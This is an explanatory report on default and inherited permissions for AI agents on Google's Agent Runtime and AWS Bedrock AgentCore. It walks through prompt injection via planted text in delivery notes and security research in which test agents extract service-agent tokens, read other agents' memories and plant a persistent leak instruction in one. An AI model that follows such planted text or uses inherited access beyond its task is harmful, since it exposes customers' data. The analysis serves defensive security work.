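# Default permissions and inherited access in managed AI agent platforms

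## Identities, permissions and trust on a hosted agent platform

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, and carries out the actions the model picks. The tools might search a database, send an email or run code. A company can run agents on its own computers or use a managed agent platform, a hosted service that runs them and supplies their computing, memory, tools and identity. Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft sell such services; AWS's is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The company that runs the platform is the provider, and the organisation that deploys agents on it is the customer.

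An agent's identity matters because a cloud service decides whether to answer a request largely based on who sent it. An agent that reads a customer's database has to use some identity, and it can then do whatever that identity is allowed to do. The identity can be a machine account that the provider created, a role that a deployment tool generated, an identity made from a template, or that of an employee who signed in. In several of these cases, nobody deliberately chose the agent's permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, treats an agent's privileges as what determines how much risk it can introduce, and advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

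### One request, step by step

Take an invented furniture retailer whose agent tells dispatchers where orders are. A dispatcher types: has order 4417 left the warehouse?

1. The message reaches the platform, which checks who the dispatcher is and whether that person may call this agent.
2. The platform runs the agent's code on the provider's machines, under whatever identity the agent has. The cloud's permission system checks that the platform may use that identity.
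3. The agent's code sends the question to a language model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model is a cloud service too, so the cloud checks whether the agent's identity may call it. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* includes permission to call models for this reason.
4. The model returns text that amounts to "look up order 4417". Nobody checks an identity here. The model holds no permissions of its own and only produces words for the agent's code to act on.
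5. The agent's code calls the lookup tool and presents a credential, which the tool checks.
6. The tool queries the orders database. The database service looks at the identity behind the query, the action and the record, and allows or refuses.
7. The record goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes the answer. Again there is no check, so a sentence that a stranger typed into the order's delivery notes arrives alongside everything else.

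The platform checks the dispatcher once, on entry. The database checks the agent, or the tool if the tool has its own account. The database can apply the dispatcher's permissions only if it receives the dispatcher's own credential.

### The vocabulary of permissions

A *principal* is any identity, human or machine, that can be granted permissions. The dispatcher is a principal, and so is the account the agent runs under. A *service account* is a machine identity that software uses in place of a person's login. A nightly backup job, for example, runs under a service account, so it keeps running after its author leaves the company. A *policy* is a written rule about access, such as "the dispatch team may read the orders table".

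Google Cloud and AWS use the word *role* differently. On Google Cloud, a role is a named set of permissions that a policy grants to a principal. For example, a "viewer" of stored files can read them and do nothing else. On AWS, a role is an identity that a person or service assumes temporarily. An AWS *execution role* is the role whose permissions an agent has while it runs.

Software that acts for someone usually presents an *access token*, a string that represents limited permission for a limited time. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for issuing these tokens, gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer signs in to a server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token, so the service never learns the customer's password. A token's *OAuth scope* limits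 which interfaces it may be used with. In a Google Cloud example, a service account has an administrator's role over stored files, but the machine it runs on has a read-only storage scope. Software on that machine that uses Google's standard tools can read the files but cannot change them.

*Least privilege* is the rule that an identity should hold only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

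### The customer's side and the provider's side

Google groups a customer's resources into projects, and AWS groups them into accounts. A hosted agent spans the customer's project and others that the provider keeps for itself. According to Google Cloud's *Using Private Service Connect interface with Agent Runtime*, the agent's code runs in a "Google-owned tenant project", on a network that cannot reach the customer's private network until the customer builds a connection. The retailer's orders table stays in the retailer's own project.

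Either the retailer or Google can manage the identity. The retailer can create a service account in its own project, and can disable or delete it there. A *service agent* is a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can act in a customer's project. Google Cloud creates these accounts outside the customer's projects and automatically grants many of them the roles they need, which can include permissions over the customer's data. Service agents don't appear in the project's list of service accounts, and the project's permissions page shows their roles only if an administrator ticks a box to include grants that Google made.

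AWS places the execution role in the customer's account and attaches a trust policy that specifies who may assume the role. For AgentCore, the policy names AWS's agent service and includes a condition that limits it to requests connected with the customer's own account. AWS also separates the role's permissions from those of the developer who deploys the agent. The developer may need permission to create roles, storage and build jobs, which the running agent does not need.

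### Effective access

What an agent can in fact do is a set of pairs, each made of an action and a resource: (read, orders), say, or (delete, payroll). As a formula:

> effective access = ((direct grants ∪ inherited grants) ∩ ceilings ∩ token scope) − explicit denials

The sign ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only the pairs found in both. Direct grants name this agent, while inherited grants reach it through a shared identity, a template, a generated role or a person. A ceiling limits what other rules can grant but grants nothing itself. An explicit denial overrides any grant.

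The formula follows the vendors' own descriptions fairly closely. In AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, grants attached to an identity and grants attached to a resource in the same account add up, a permissions boundary (one of AWS's ceilings) limits the result to what the boundary also allows, and an explicit denial overrides both. Google Cloud evaluates three main types of policy for each request: limits on which resources a principal is eligible to access, denials, and grants. The request fails if any of them blocks it.

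Suppose the retailer has two data stores, a database table of orders and a folder of payroll files. Three actions are possible on each, which makes six pairs of action and data store. The agent's builder wants it to read orders and grants only that permission. But the agent runs under a shared identity that has an editing role over the whole project.

| Rule applied | Pairs that remain |
|---|---|
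| Direct grant: read orders | (read, orders) |
| Inherited grant: read, write and delete across the project | all six |
| Ceiling: no agent may delete anything | (read, orders), (write, orders), (read, payroll), (write, payroll) |
| Token scope: full use of the database, read-only use of file storage | (read, orders), (write, orders), (read, payroll) |
| Explicit denial: no machine identity may write to orders | (read, orders), (read, payroll) |

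The agent has two pairs, although the builder asked for only one. Each limit removed something dangerous, as its author intended, but none covered reading payroll, so the agent can still read everyone's salary. Without the inherited role, the agent would have had only (read, orders), from the direct grant, and the other three rules would have had nothing to remove.

Inherited access also grows without any change to the agent's settings. On Google Cloud, a grant on a project applies to everything inside it. If the retailer adds a data store of customer complaints to the project next month, the shared identity can read it from the first day.

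The vendors' real rules are messier than the formula, sometimes in ways that matter:

- Ceilings can leak. AWS (2025) describes a case in which a resource's own policy grants access directly to a running session of a role. A permissions boundary that merely fails to mention the action does not stop that grant, though an explicit denial does.
- Scopes can leak too. The scopes on Google's virtual machines do not apply to calls over gRPC, an alternative protocol for reaching a service. Google Cloud in fact recommends setting the broadest scope and controlling access through roles, which leaves the token-scope term doing almost no work.
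- A ceiling may cover only some actions. Which permissions a Google boundary policy can block depends on the version of the policy.
- The formula assumes a fresh check for every request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and go on relying on a stale "allow".

It also describes one principal at a time, so an agent acting for a person needs two calculations, one for the person and one for the agent's software.

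### How text can redirect an agent

Programs with more authority than the people who run them were a known hazard long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem with a story about a computer-sharing company whose users could all run its compiler, a program that translates code. To collect usage statistics, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for optional debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

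A *confused deputy* is a program, like this compiler, that has more authority than its caller and can be led to use it on the caller's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own and the user's, which it had no way to keep apart. The code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. Inherited access can cause the same problem in an agent, because a role change elsewhere can make the builder's unchanged code wrong.

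Hardy's remedy was to make the program specify which authority it was using for each file, through a token that both named the file and carried the permission to write to it. A compiler can follow such a rule because its code already specifies which output is which. A language model is a harder case, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, text typed into a form runs as a command to the database. Developers can prevent this because a database can treat input strictly as data. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, which makes it vulnerable to *prompt injection*, where a line hidden in a job applicant's CV, for example, may work as an instruction to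 approve the candidate.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to rank instructions above data, labeling outside text as such, or scanning for attacks. Some risk remains, and the sensible way to estimate it is to ask what would happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. The answer depends on the agent's permissions. Limiting them helps no matter how well a particular model resists attacks, because a database that denies the agent access will still do so when the model has been fooled.

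Agents also increase the number of people who can confuse a program into misusing its access. In Hardy's case, the person who did so was a user of the system. The retailer's agent reads delivery notes, so a supplier without a login can write in one that the reply should include the warehouse managers' salaries. With (read, payroll) in its effective access, the agent could fetch them. If it can also send email, it could send them outside the company.

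### Three trust models

How far that supplier gets depends on whose authority the agent is using. In each of the three common arrangements, the customer has to trust different people.

An agent can run as part of the provider's service, under an identity that the provider created and manages, as with Google's service agents. This works without any setup, but the customer has to trust the provider to choose a sensible role and guard the credentials. If several agents share the identity, the customer also has to trust everyone who can deploy one of them, since each deployer gets the same access. A hostile instruction to one agent can expose anything the shared identity can reach, including data stores that only another agent needs. Incidents are also harder to investigate. Google Cloud acknowledges that it can be hard to tell from its logs for whom a service agent was acting, and only some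 service agents record the original requester.

**An agent can be its own principal.** The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this arrangement, with separate keys or certificates for each agent. Google and Microsoft both sell a version called *agent identity*, though their designs differ. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an agent with Google's version starts with access to models and to its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes, and any further access must be granted. This puts more trust in the customer's administrators, who can undo the benefit of per-agent permissions in a single step, because Google also lets them grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation at once.

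A hostile instruction to such an agent can reach everything the agent has access to, whoever gives it. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* describes ordinary software similarly, stating that an application acting as itself has "fully unconstrained access" to whatever its assigned role governs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere on a company's machines. An insider without administrator's rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. A separate identity would limit the damage, but the agent would still be a confused deputy, using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

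When an agent acts as a person's delegate, it presents a token from that person's sign-in and can do no more than that person can. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines the agent's permissions as the intersection of the user's and the application's. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* argues for this arrangement when an assistant works closely with one user, since it is then acting for that user anyway. The customer has to trust that the person's own access is no broader than it should be, that the person understood what they approved, and that the platform keeps the token safe.

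Delegation solves only part of the furniture retailer's problem. A dispatcher has no access to payroll, so the agent has none while it works for a dispatcher, and the supplier's planted sentence fails. When the payroll manager asks about the same order, the agent reads the same sentence with the payroll manager's authority and can access the salaries, unless the token's scope or the application's own permissions exclude them. Delegation stops users from gaining access through the agent that they don't have themselves, but it does little to stop an outsider from planting text that exploits a privileged user's access. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the agent would lose access to payroll when it opened the supplier's note,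 whoever had asked. None of the three arrangements does this by itself, because each sets the agent's authority by who runs or calls it, regardless of who wrote what it reads.

An agent can act under more than one identity within a single request, so its effective access has to be worked out for each call. Google Cloud distinguishes the user's identity, the agent's identity and a delegated identity that combines them. For example, an agent might query a company database as itself, then use the user's token to open the user's task list. The logs show only the agent's identity for the database query, but both identities for the delegated call to the task list.

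## Google: one provider-managed identity shared by all agents in a project

Google runs its customers' agents on Agent Runtime, formerly Vertex AI Agent Engine. The names of its accounts and permissions still use the term "reasoning engine". Developers can choose an identity for each agent they deploy there. If they don't, the agent runs as the AI Platform Reasoning Engine Service Agent, an identity it shares with every other agent in the project that was deployed without one.

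### A deployment with no identity setting

Suppose the furniture retailer deploys its order agent this way. Going by Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, in its August 2026 version, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. An administrator gives the developer the Agent Platform User role on the retailer's project, which covers the use of Agent Runtime.
2. The developer submits the agent's code, either as source files or as a packaged object. Google's software puts a packaged object in a storage bucket (a named container for files) on its way to the platform. Source files need no bucket.
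3. Google builds the code into an image that its machines can run. If the project has no Reasoning Engine Service Agent yet, Google creates one and grants it a ready-made role over the project.
4. Google starts the agent in a tenant project of its own. When the agent's code has to call a Google service, it gets an access token for the service agent from the machine it runs on.
5. The service that receives the call checks the service agent's permissions.

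When the retailer deploys a second agent, the service agent already exists and Google simply uses it again.

A running agent doesn't use its developer's permissions, so it can read things the developer can't. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that resources of this kind act under an identity separate from their creator's.

Developers can be wrong about which identity their agent has. *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an Agent Engine agent that needed an integration with Google Drive. The developer had given four roles to a Google-managed account, but the agent's request still failed for lack of permission. That account was the platform's general service agent, whose address differs from the Reasoning Engine Service Agent's by three characters. The most likely explanation is that the developer confused the two. This is an easy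 mistake to make, since Google's table of the platform's service agents still left out the Reasoning Engine one in July 2026. If so, the four roles did nothing for the agent, and the general service agent, which is also shared, kept unneeded permissions until somebody removed them.

### What the shared role allows

Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* lists every permission in the service agent's role. In September 2026 they came to this:

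| Area | What the role permits |
|---|---|
| Stored files | List all buckets in the project and read all files in them |
| Models | Call the project's model endpoints (the addresses at which models answer requests), and also create, change and delete them |
| Sessions | Create, read, change and delete records of conversations |
| Memories | Create, read, change and delete what agents store for later use |
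| Source code | Look up code repositories linked to the project and fetch tokens for reading them |
| Tools | List the tools and tool servers in Google's registry |
| Filtering | Send prompts and responses through Model Armor, Google's filter for hostile or sensitive text |
| Housekeeping | Write logs, metrics and traces, see basic project details and use the project's quota |

The role doesn't include permission to write or delete stored files, or any permissions for BigQuery, Google's service for large database tables. If the retailer keeps its payroll folder in a bucket and its orders table in BigQuery, the new agent can read everyone's salary from the start but can't look up an order until someone grants it more access.

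Some of the other listed permissions are riskier than they look. Google grants the role over the whole project, and nothing in the list confines an agent to its own sessions and memories. On paper, then, one agent can read another's conversations with users and change its memories, which the other agent will later read back as its own notes. An attacker who plants text for an unimportant agent to read could use this access to reach an important one. The role can also delete endpoints, so a misdirected agent could take down a model that an unrelated application depends on.

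Google warns in a note on the role that permission to create agents "implies read access" to the project's stored files through this service agent. The platform's administrator role covers everything in Agent Platform but includes no permission for Cloud Storage, so a person who holds only that role can't open the payroll folder directly. However, they can create an agent that can open it. A review of who can read an organisation's files will therefore miss people unless it also covers who can deploy agents.

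### Unit 42's hostile agent

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, tested this access in *Double Agents*, published in March 2026. Palo Alto Networks sells products for securing AI agents and cloud identities, and the article advertises several of them.

The researchers wrote the hostile agent themselves, gave it a tool built to reveal the service agent's credentials, and deployed it in a controlled environment. Any call to the hostile agent then returned a working access token, the name of the identity, and the token's scopes. With the token, the researchers could act as the service agent without going through the hostile agent. They then checked what else the token gave them access to.

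| Step | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Read files in the customer project | Worked for every storage bucket |
| Download the private Google images that form the core of the agent service | Worked, although ordinary customer accounts got refused |
| List what else those image repositories held | Worked, and revealed restricted images the researchers hadn't known about |
| Read the agent's deployment files in Google's tenant project | Worked, and exposed the names of internal Google projects and buckets |
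| Open a restricted Google bucket named in one of those files | Failed, because the service agent lacked permission |
| Alter the images that Google uses in production | Ruled out by Google, which told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from doing this |
| Tamper with an agent's packaged code to take over the machine running it | Not tested |

The researchers could access the customer's files because the role includes the four storage permissions they used, not because of a flaw in Google's permission checks. Their test confirms that the role grants these permissions as published. How much an attacker gains depends on what they can already access. A developer who can deploy agents but has no permission to read files gains access to all of them, while a project owner who can already read every bucket gains no new access.

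The access to Google's images is a different kind of finding because the token worked on the provider's side of the boundary, where no customer account should have access. It exposed Google's proprietary code, and Unit 42 argues that attackers could study the images for weaknesses. The worst outcome would have been for one customer's agent to change an image that other customers' agents run on. The evidence that this could not happen is Google's assurance about its own system, which Unit 42 reports without describing a test of its own.

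On the customer's side, Unit 42's researchers demonstrated the ability to read files in one project. Their summary makes a broader claim, that the work shows how an agent could compromise "an entire GCP environment" (GCP is Google Cloud Platform). Companies do leave passwords and keys in stored files, and an attacker could use them to gain further access, but the researchers don't report doing this.

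The study also doesn't show how an ordinary agent becomes hostile. The test began after people with permission to deploy agents had deployed a malicious one. A real attacker would first need a way to get such an agent deployed, perhaps by using a developer's stolen login. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could also publish a useful-looking agent with hidden malicious code and wait for companies to deploy it. This is plausible, since developers share pre-built agents, but the article gives no case of it on Google's platform.

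Prompt injection, which the study didn't test, would be a third way in. Planted text could make a legitimate agent reveal its credentials only if the agent's tools allow it. The retailer's agent can only look up orders, so text in a delivery note can't make it fetch a token. An agent that can run code it has just written is much more exposed. An attacker may not need the token if the agent has a tool for reading files, because planted text can direct that tool to the payroll folder and the service agent's role will allow the access.

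Google has since changed the deployment process in its Agent Development Kit, which the researchers used, and Unit 42 warns that its sample code may no longer work. The change affects one way of getting the token, but the role that gives the token its access still had all four storage permissions in September.

Unit 42 had also described this pattern in 2024, when its ModeLeak research reported that someone allowed to run custom training jobs on Vertex AI could gain the broader permissions of the service agent those jobs ran under. Google Cloud now describes the permission to create such jobs as highly privileged, because it "effectively grants editor-level access" to other services in the project, such as Cloud Storage and BigQuery. In both cases, anyone allowed to run code on the platform also gained the permissions of the platform's account. The training jobs were worse because their service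 agent can also change data.

### Broad scopes and missing grants

Unit 42 also reports that the token's default OAuth scopes covered far more than an agent needs, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and that the customer couldn't edit them. Unit 42 warns that access could extend from the cloud project into the company's Google Workspace, the suite that holds its email and documents.

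However, a scope can only limit permissions that have been granted. The service agent had no Workspace permissions by default, so it couldn't read anyone's email even with the Gmail scope. Unit 42 accepts this and calls the missing permissions an effective boundary. Its broader claim that overly wide scopes can "effectively bypass" least privilege is too strong, because such scopes fail to add a limit but don't override the limits that other rules set.

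A weaker but reasonable concern remains. With scopes this wide, Workspace data stays protected only if nobody grants the service agent access to it. People do share documents with Google's service accounts. For instance, when a BigQuery table draws on a Google Sheets file, Google tells customers to share the file with an Agent Platform service account. If someone shared a spreadsheet with the Reasoning Engine Service Agent so that one agent could use it, the scopes wouldn't stop the project's other agents from opening it.

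Wide scopes are consistent with Google's advice for virtual machines, but customers can narrow the scopes on those machines. Unit 42's complaint is stronger for the agent platform, where customers could not narrow them.

### A service account of the customer's own

Google suggested to Unit 42 that customers replace the default identity with a custom service account. The retailer creates an account in its own project, grants it the roles the order agent needs, and specifies it when deploying the agent. The order agent can then read the orders table but nothing in payroll.

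A custom account also lets the retailer limit which developers can deploy agents with it. A developer must first hold the Service Account User role on that account. Google's setup instructions include no equivalent step for the default service agent.

Google expects a custom account to need the Agent Platform User role, which developers also get so they can deploy agents. An agent with that role may be able to create further agents. If its code, or an attacker with its token, created one without naming an identity, the new agent would run as the shared service agent and could read every file in the project. Google doesn't discuss this scenario, and the agent would need a way to call the deployment interface, but the possibility is a reason to review the suggested role before accepting it. Google says its ready-made roles often include more permissions than a principal needs, and recommends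 that customers write their own.

The shared service agent also stays in the project. Customers who build their own container images still need it, because Agent Runtime uses it to fetch those images. So if 11 teams move to custom accounts and a twelfth leaves the setting blank, the twelfth team's agents still use the shared service agent.

Customers don't have to create a separate service account for each agent. Google describes service accounts as shared across agents, and a busy team may well use one account for everything. The customer then controls the permissions, but the agents still share them. Google Cloud's guide to custom service accounts for training and prediction jobs gives a maximum of 20 accounts per project, region and service. If the same limit applies to Agent Runtime, a project with more than 20 agents in one region can't give each its own account.

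### An identity for each agent

Google's newer alternative is agent identity, which lasts as long as the agent it belongs to. In 2026, Google's Abhishek Hemrajani announced in *What's new in IAM* that agent identity for Agent Runtime was generally available.

Two roles give such an agent its limited initial access. Agent Default Access covers basic logging and model calls across the project. Agent Context Editor lets the agent work only with its own sessions, memories and sandboxes (isolated spaces for running code). Neither role gives access to the project's stored files. Agent identity also binds access tokens to the agent's running environment, which makes stolen tokens much harder to use.

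| | Default service agent | Custom service account | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Every agent in the project with no identity setting | Whichever agents the customer assigns to it | One agent |
| Reads the project's stored files at the start | Yes, all of them | Only if the customer grants it | No |
| Sessions and memories | Those of the whole project | Depends on the roles granted | The agent's own |
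| Work for the customer | None | Create the account, grant roles, authorise the developer, name the account | Choose the setting, grant any further roles |

According to Google Cloud, the retailer can create the identity before it uploads any code. An administrator can then give that identity access to the orders table before deployment, so the agent never has to run with the wrong permissions.

In August 2026, Google Cloud recommended agent identity on its setup page but stated there that agents use the Reasoning Engine Service Agent by default. Developers have to request agent identity in every deployment method Google documents, including the command-line tool it offers to learners for quick prototypes. Learners are probably among those most likely to leave it out, because they are less likely to know about it.

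It's less certain that the default was still the same at the end of the year. The September 2026 role reference still contained the service agent's role, with the same permissions as in July and the warning about stored files. That fits an unchanged default but doesn't prove it, since Google could have kept the role for older agents after moving new ones to something else. Customers can check this for their own agents, because the platform records an "effective identity" for each. If an agent has its own identity, the effective identity is a name containing the agent's identifier. Otherwise, it is the service agent or service account that the agent runs as.

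### Twelve agents and one data set

The more agents share an identity, the more unneeded access each new role can create. Suppose the retailer now runs 12 agents in one project, all on the default identity, and the agent that answers complaints needs a new BigQuery data set of customer letters. The default role doesn't cover BigQuery, so an administrator follows Google's instructions and adds a role to the service agent. That single grant lets all 12 agents read the letters, although only the complaints agent needs to.

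Suppose that over a year each of the 12 agents needs one data set that no other agent uses. With a shared identity, the 12 grants produce 12 × 12 = 144 links, of which 132 serve no purpose. With separate identities, the same 12 grants produce 12 links. Sharing would reduce the number of grants only if several agents needed the same data. If the retailer then deploys a thirteenth agent on the default identity, that agent can read all 12 data sets before anyone has decided what it should have access to.

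Each extra link gives an attacker another way to reach the data. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking control of any given agent, and that the chances are independent. If only the complaints agent can read the letters, the risk to them from this source is 2% a year. If all 12 agents can, it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Real agents differ greatly in what they read and which tools they have, so the calculation mainly shows that risk rises as more agents gain access. It also suggests that the weakest of the 12, perhaps a forgotten prototype, could matter more to the safety of the letters than the agent built to handle them.

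Giving each agent its own identity removes the extra links only as long as administrators grant data access to agents one at a time. A group grant, to every agent in a project or organisation at once, brings them back. For the letters, the choices compare like this, if the retailer's organisation has five projects with 12 agents each:

| Who receives the grant | Grants made | Links created |
|---|---|---|
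| The service agent that 12 agents share | 1 | 12 |
| The complaints agent's own identity | 1 | 1 |
| All agents in the project, each with its own identity | 1 | 12 |
| All agents in the organisation, each with its own identity | 1 | 60 |

Google Cloud intends group grants for permissions that every agent needs, such as writing logs, calling models and using the project's quota, and advises customers to grant access to data agent by agent. This division is sensible, but the platform relies on administrators to follow it. An administrator fixing an agent's permission error under a deadline can use either kind of grant, and the group grant also prevents the same error in the next agent. A group grant also applies to agents that don't exist yet, so an agent deployed months later would start with access to the letters.

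In its examples, Google suggests granting all agents in a project some basic roles, including one that covers model calls, sessions and memory. Google describes the default Agent Context Editor role as limited to an agent's own sessions and memories, but mentions no such limit for this one. If there is none, a customer who follows the example lets its agents read each other's conversations again, something that separate identities had prevented.

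Granting access to a group of separate identities is still better in some respects than using a shared service agent. The logs record which of the 12 agents read the letters, and an administrator who notices the mistake can replace the group grant with a grant to the complaints agent alone, without giving any agent a new identity.

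## AWS: roles generated when an agent is deployed

An agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs under an execution role in the customer's account, and AWS's deployment tools normally create a separate role for each agent. This avoids the shared identity that Google's agents get by default. But in late 2025, one of those tools was giving the roles it generated account-wide permissions, so the agents could still access each other's data.

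### How an agent gets its execution role

Customers can write the role themselves or let an AWS tool create it. Those who write it can start from an AWS sample policy that covers basics such as calling models and writing logs.

AgentCore's console, the website where customers manage the service, can create the role instead. The person deploying the agent then needs permission to create roles and policies whose names follow a fixed pattern.

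AWS also offers a starter toolkit, a command-line program for getting a first agent running quickly. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit generates an execution role if the developer doesn't specify one. The role's name ends in a code derived from the agent's name, so agents with different names get different roles. The toolkit creates another role for the service that builds the agent's software package, but the running agent doesn't use that one.

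The account also contains *service-linked roles*, which AWS defines so that its services can do their own work there. They resemble Google's service agents, but the customer's agents don't run under them. AgentCore uses one to manage network connections, for example, and another to get the tokens it uses to authenticate agents. The original version of AWS's *BedrockAgentCoreRuntimeIdentityServiceRolePolicy* gives the token role three actions, all for getting these tokens, and no access to the customer's files. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS extended the three actions to all resources in November 2026. Customers can't edit this policy, and AWS's changes to it apply to existing roles without the customer's approval.

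The developer's own permissions are also separate, but a developer can gain access by deploying an agent, as on Google's platform. AWS offers a standard policy for AgentCore users that lets them assign an agent any existing role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name. If the furniture retailer has such a role for a payroll agent, every developer with the standard policy can deploy an agent that reads payroll.

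Developers who use the toolkit need stronger permissions because they must create roles with such names and attach policies to them. The naming rule protects the account's other roles, but AWS's suggested permissions don't limit which policies developers can attach. A developer could therefore give a new role administrator rights and run an agent under it.

### What the generated policy allowed

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 deployed a test agent with the toolkit and examined the role the toolkit generated. An attacker who took over one agent could use its role against all the other AgentCore agents in the account, so Unit 42 named the problem "Agent God Mode".

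Each statement in an AWS policy lists actions and the resources they apply to. An asterisk in a resource's name matches anything, so "memory/*" means every memory in the account. Unit 42 found these asterisks in the statements for memories, container images, code interpreters and other agents.

AgentCore stores an agent's conversations, and the facts it extracts from them, in a separate resource called a memory. An agent has to read and write its own memory, but the asterisk also let it read and write every other agent's. For example, an agent that answers questions about parking could read what customers had told the complaints agent, or plant false records in that agent's memory.

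AgentCore needs permission to fetch an agent's own container image, the package that holds a program's code and the files it needs to run. The statement for Amazon's container registry let the generated role download every image in the account, including those of applications unrelated to agents. Images can contain source code, internal files and sometimes passwords.

A code interpreter is an isolated environment where an agent can run code that it has written. The role could start sessions and run code on every interpreter in the account, including any with permissions that the agent lacks.

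The role could also send requests to every other agent in the account. The receiving agent acts on a request with its own role, tools and memory, so an agent with little access could act through one with broad access. This is less reliable for an attacker than downloading an image, because the other agent's model may refuse the request and the agent can only do what its tools allow.

AWS's security team told Unit 42 that the generated roles have a "flat permission structure" that doesn't follow least privilege, and that nobody should use them in production. AWS also added a warning to its documentation.

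For access to memories, ten separate roles that each cover every memory are no safer than one role that ten agents share.

### How an image can reveal a memory's identifier

The memory permissions are harder to exploit alone than they look. To read a memory, an agent must supply its identifier, which ends in ten characters in Unit 42's example. If AWS picks these at random from letters and digits, there are 62¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁷, possibilities, far too many to guess. The permission to download images gets around this:

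1. An attacker takes control of an unimportant agent and can use its role.
2. The attacker uses the role to download the image of a more valuable agent.
3. The image contains a file of configuration settings, which includes the identifier of that agent's memory.
4. With the identifier, the attacker uses the first agent's memory permissions to read the valuable agent's conversations or add records to them.

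Unit 42's researchers used a token from the first agent's role to download another agent's image, and found the identifier inside. They say an attacker could then read and change the memory.

They also assume that the attacker already controls an agent. As on Google's platform, an attacker using only planted text can misuse the role only as far as the agent's tools allow. However, BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports that code running inside the agent's environment can access the role's credentials (BeyondTrust sells products for managing privileged access).

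Removing the identifier from the image would help, but the identifier is hard to keep secret. Developers need it to configure and debug their agents, so it may well appear in logs, source code or support tickets. Narrowing the memory permissions is the better fix because it works even when the attacker knows the identifier. The customer should also narrow the image permissions, because the images contain other things worth stealing.

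### Running code under another role

When an agent sends code to an interpreter, the code runs under the interpreter's role. This can be sensible, since the retailer might want its finance agent's code to read payroll files without giving the agent itself that permission. But anyone who can use the interpreter can also use that role's permissions.

Suppose the order agent's role allows it to read orders and, through the generated wildcard, to use any interpreter. The finance team has an interpreter that can read payroll. An attacker who controls the order agent sends that interpreter a short program that opens the payroll folder and returns its contents. The storage service checks the interpreter's role, which allows it to read payroll, and returns the files. The order agent's own role never had payroll access, so an administrator who checked only that role's data permissions would find nothing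 wrong.

If P(role) is the set of action–resource pairs that a role permits, the agent's reach is:

> reach = P(agent's role) ∪ P(interpreter role 1) ∪ … ∪ P(interpreter role n)

Here n is the number of interpreters the agent can use. In the example, the agent's own role adds (read, orders), and the finance interpreter adds (read, payroll) and (write, reports). With a wildcard, n is the number of interpreters in the account, so the agent can gain permissions when another team later creates an interpreter. An interpreter adds nothing if its role permits only what the agent can already do.

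Like Hardy's compiler, the interpreter uses its authority on behalf of someone else, but it is designed to run whatever program it receives. Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't help here, because the interpreter contains no model. The customer has to control who can call the interpreter and what its role allows.

Identities other than agents can call an interpreter directly if they have the right permission, according to *AWS AgentCore* by Sonrai Security, another company that sells cloud security products. To find out who can read payroll, the retailer would have to list the identities that can use the finance interpreter as well as those with access to the folder.

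### Mitigant's tests

Unit 42 demonstrated part of the attack path from an image to a memory, but described the use of interpreters and other agents mainly as risks that followed from the policy. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reports running all four kinds of attack. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells simulated cloud attacks, including this one.

The test creates two agents in one AWS account and gives the attacking agent the toolkit's wildcard role. In June 2026 the outcomes were as follows:

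| Permission | What Torkura reports |
|---|---|
| Download images | The attacking agent downloaded the other agent's image and recovered its memory identifier |
| Read and write memories | One request returned the other agent's conversation history, and another planted an instruction there |
| Use interpreters | The test ran this attack, but Torkura names no data that the agent gained through it |
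| Send requests to agents | The attacking agent could send the other agent any prompt and receive the answer |

Unit 42's most important findings concern memory. The conversation history included access keys, revenue figures and identity checks, though these were presumably invented, since Unit 42 had created the victim agent for the test. The attacking agent also planted an instruction for the victim to leak information in every later reply. AgentCore turned this instruction into a long-term memory record, so it would still affect the victim in new conversations. Narrowing the attacking agent's role afterwards would stop further writes, but an administrator would still have to find and delete that record.

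Torkura is cautious about the interpreter attack, which gives an attacker access only if the account contains an interpreter with a more powerful role. The result in a test account is therefore weak evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

It's less clear how much the image download mattered in this test. Torkura calls the identifier the only barrier to another agent's memory, but the recorded activity also includes a request to list the account's memories. If the attacking agent could make that request, it might not have needed the image. But the request could equally have come from the software running the test.

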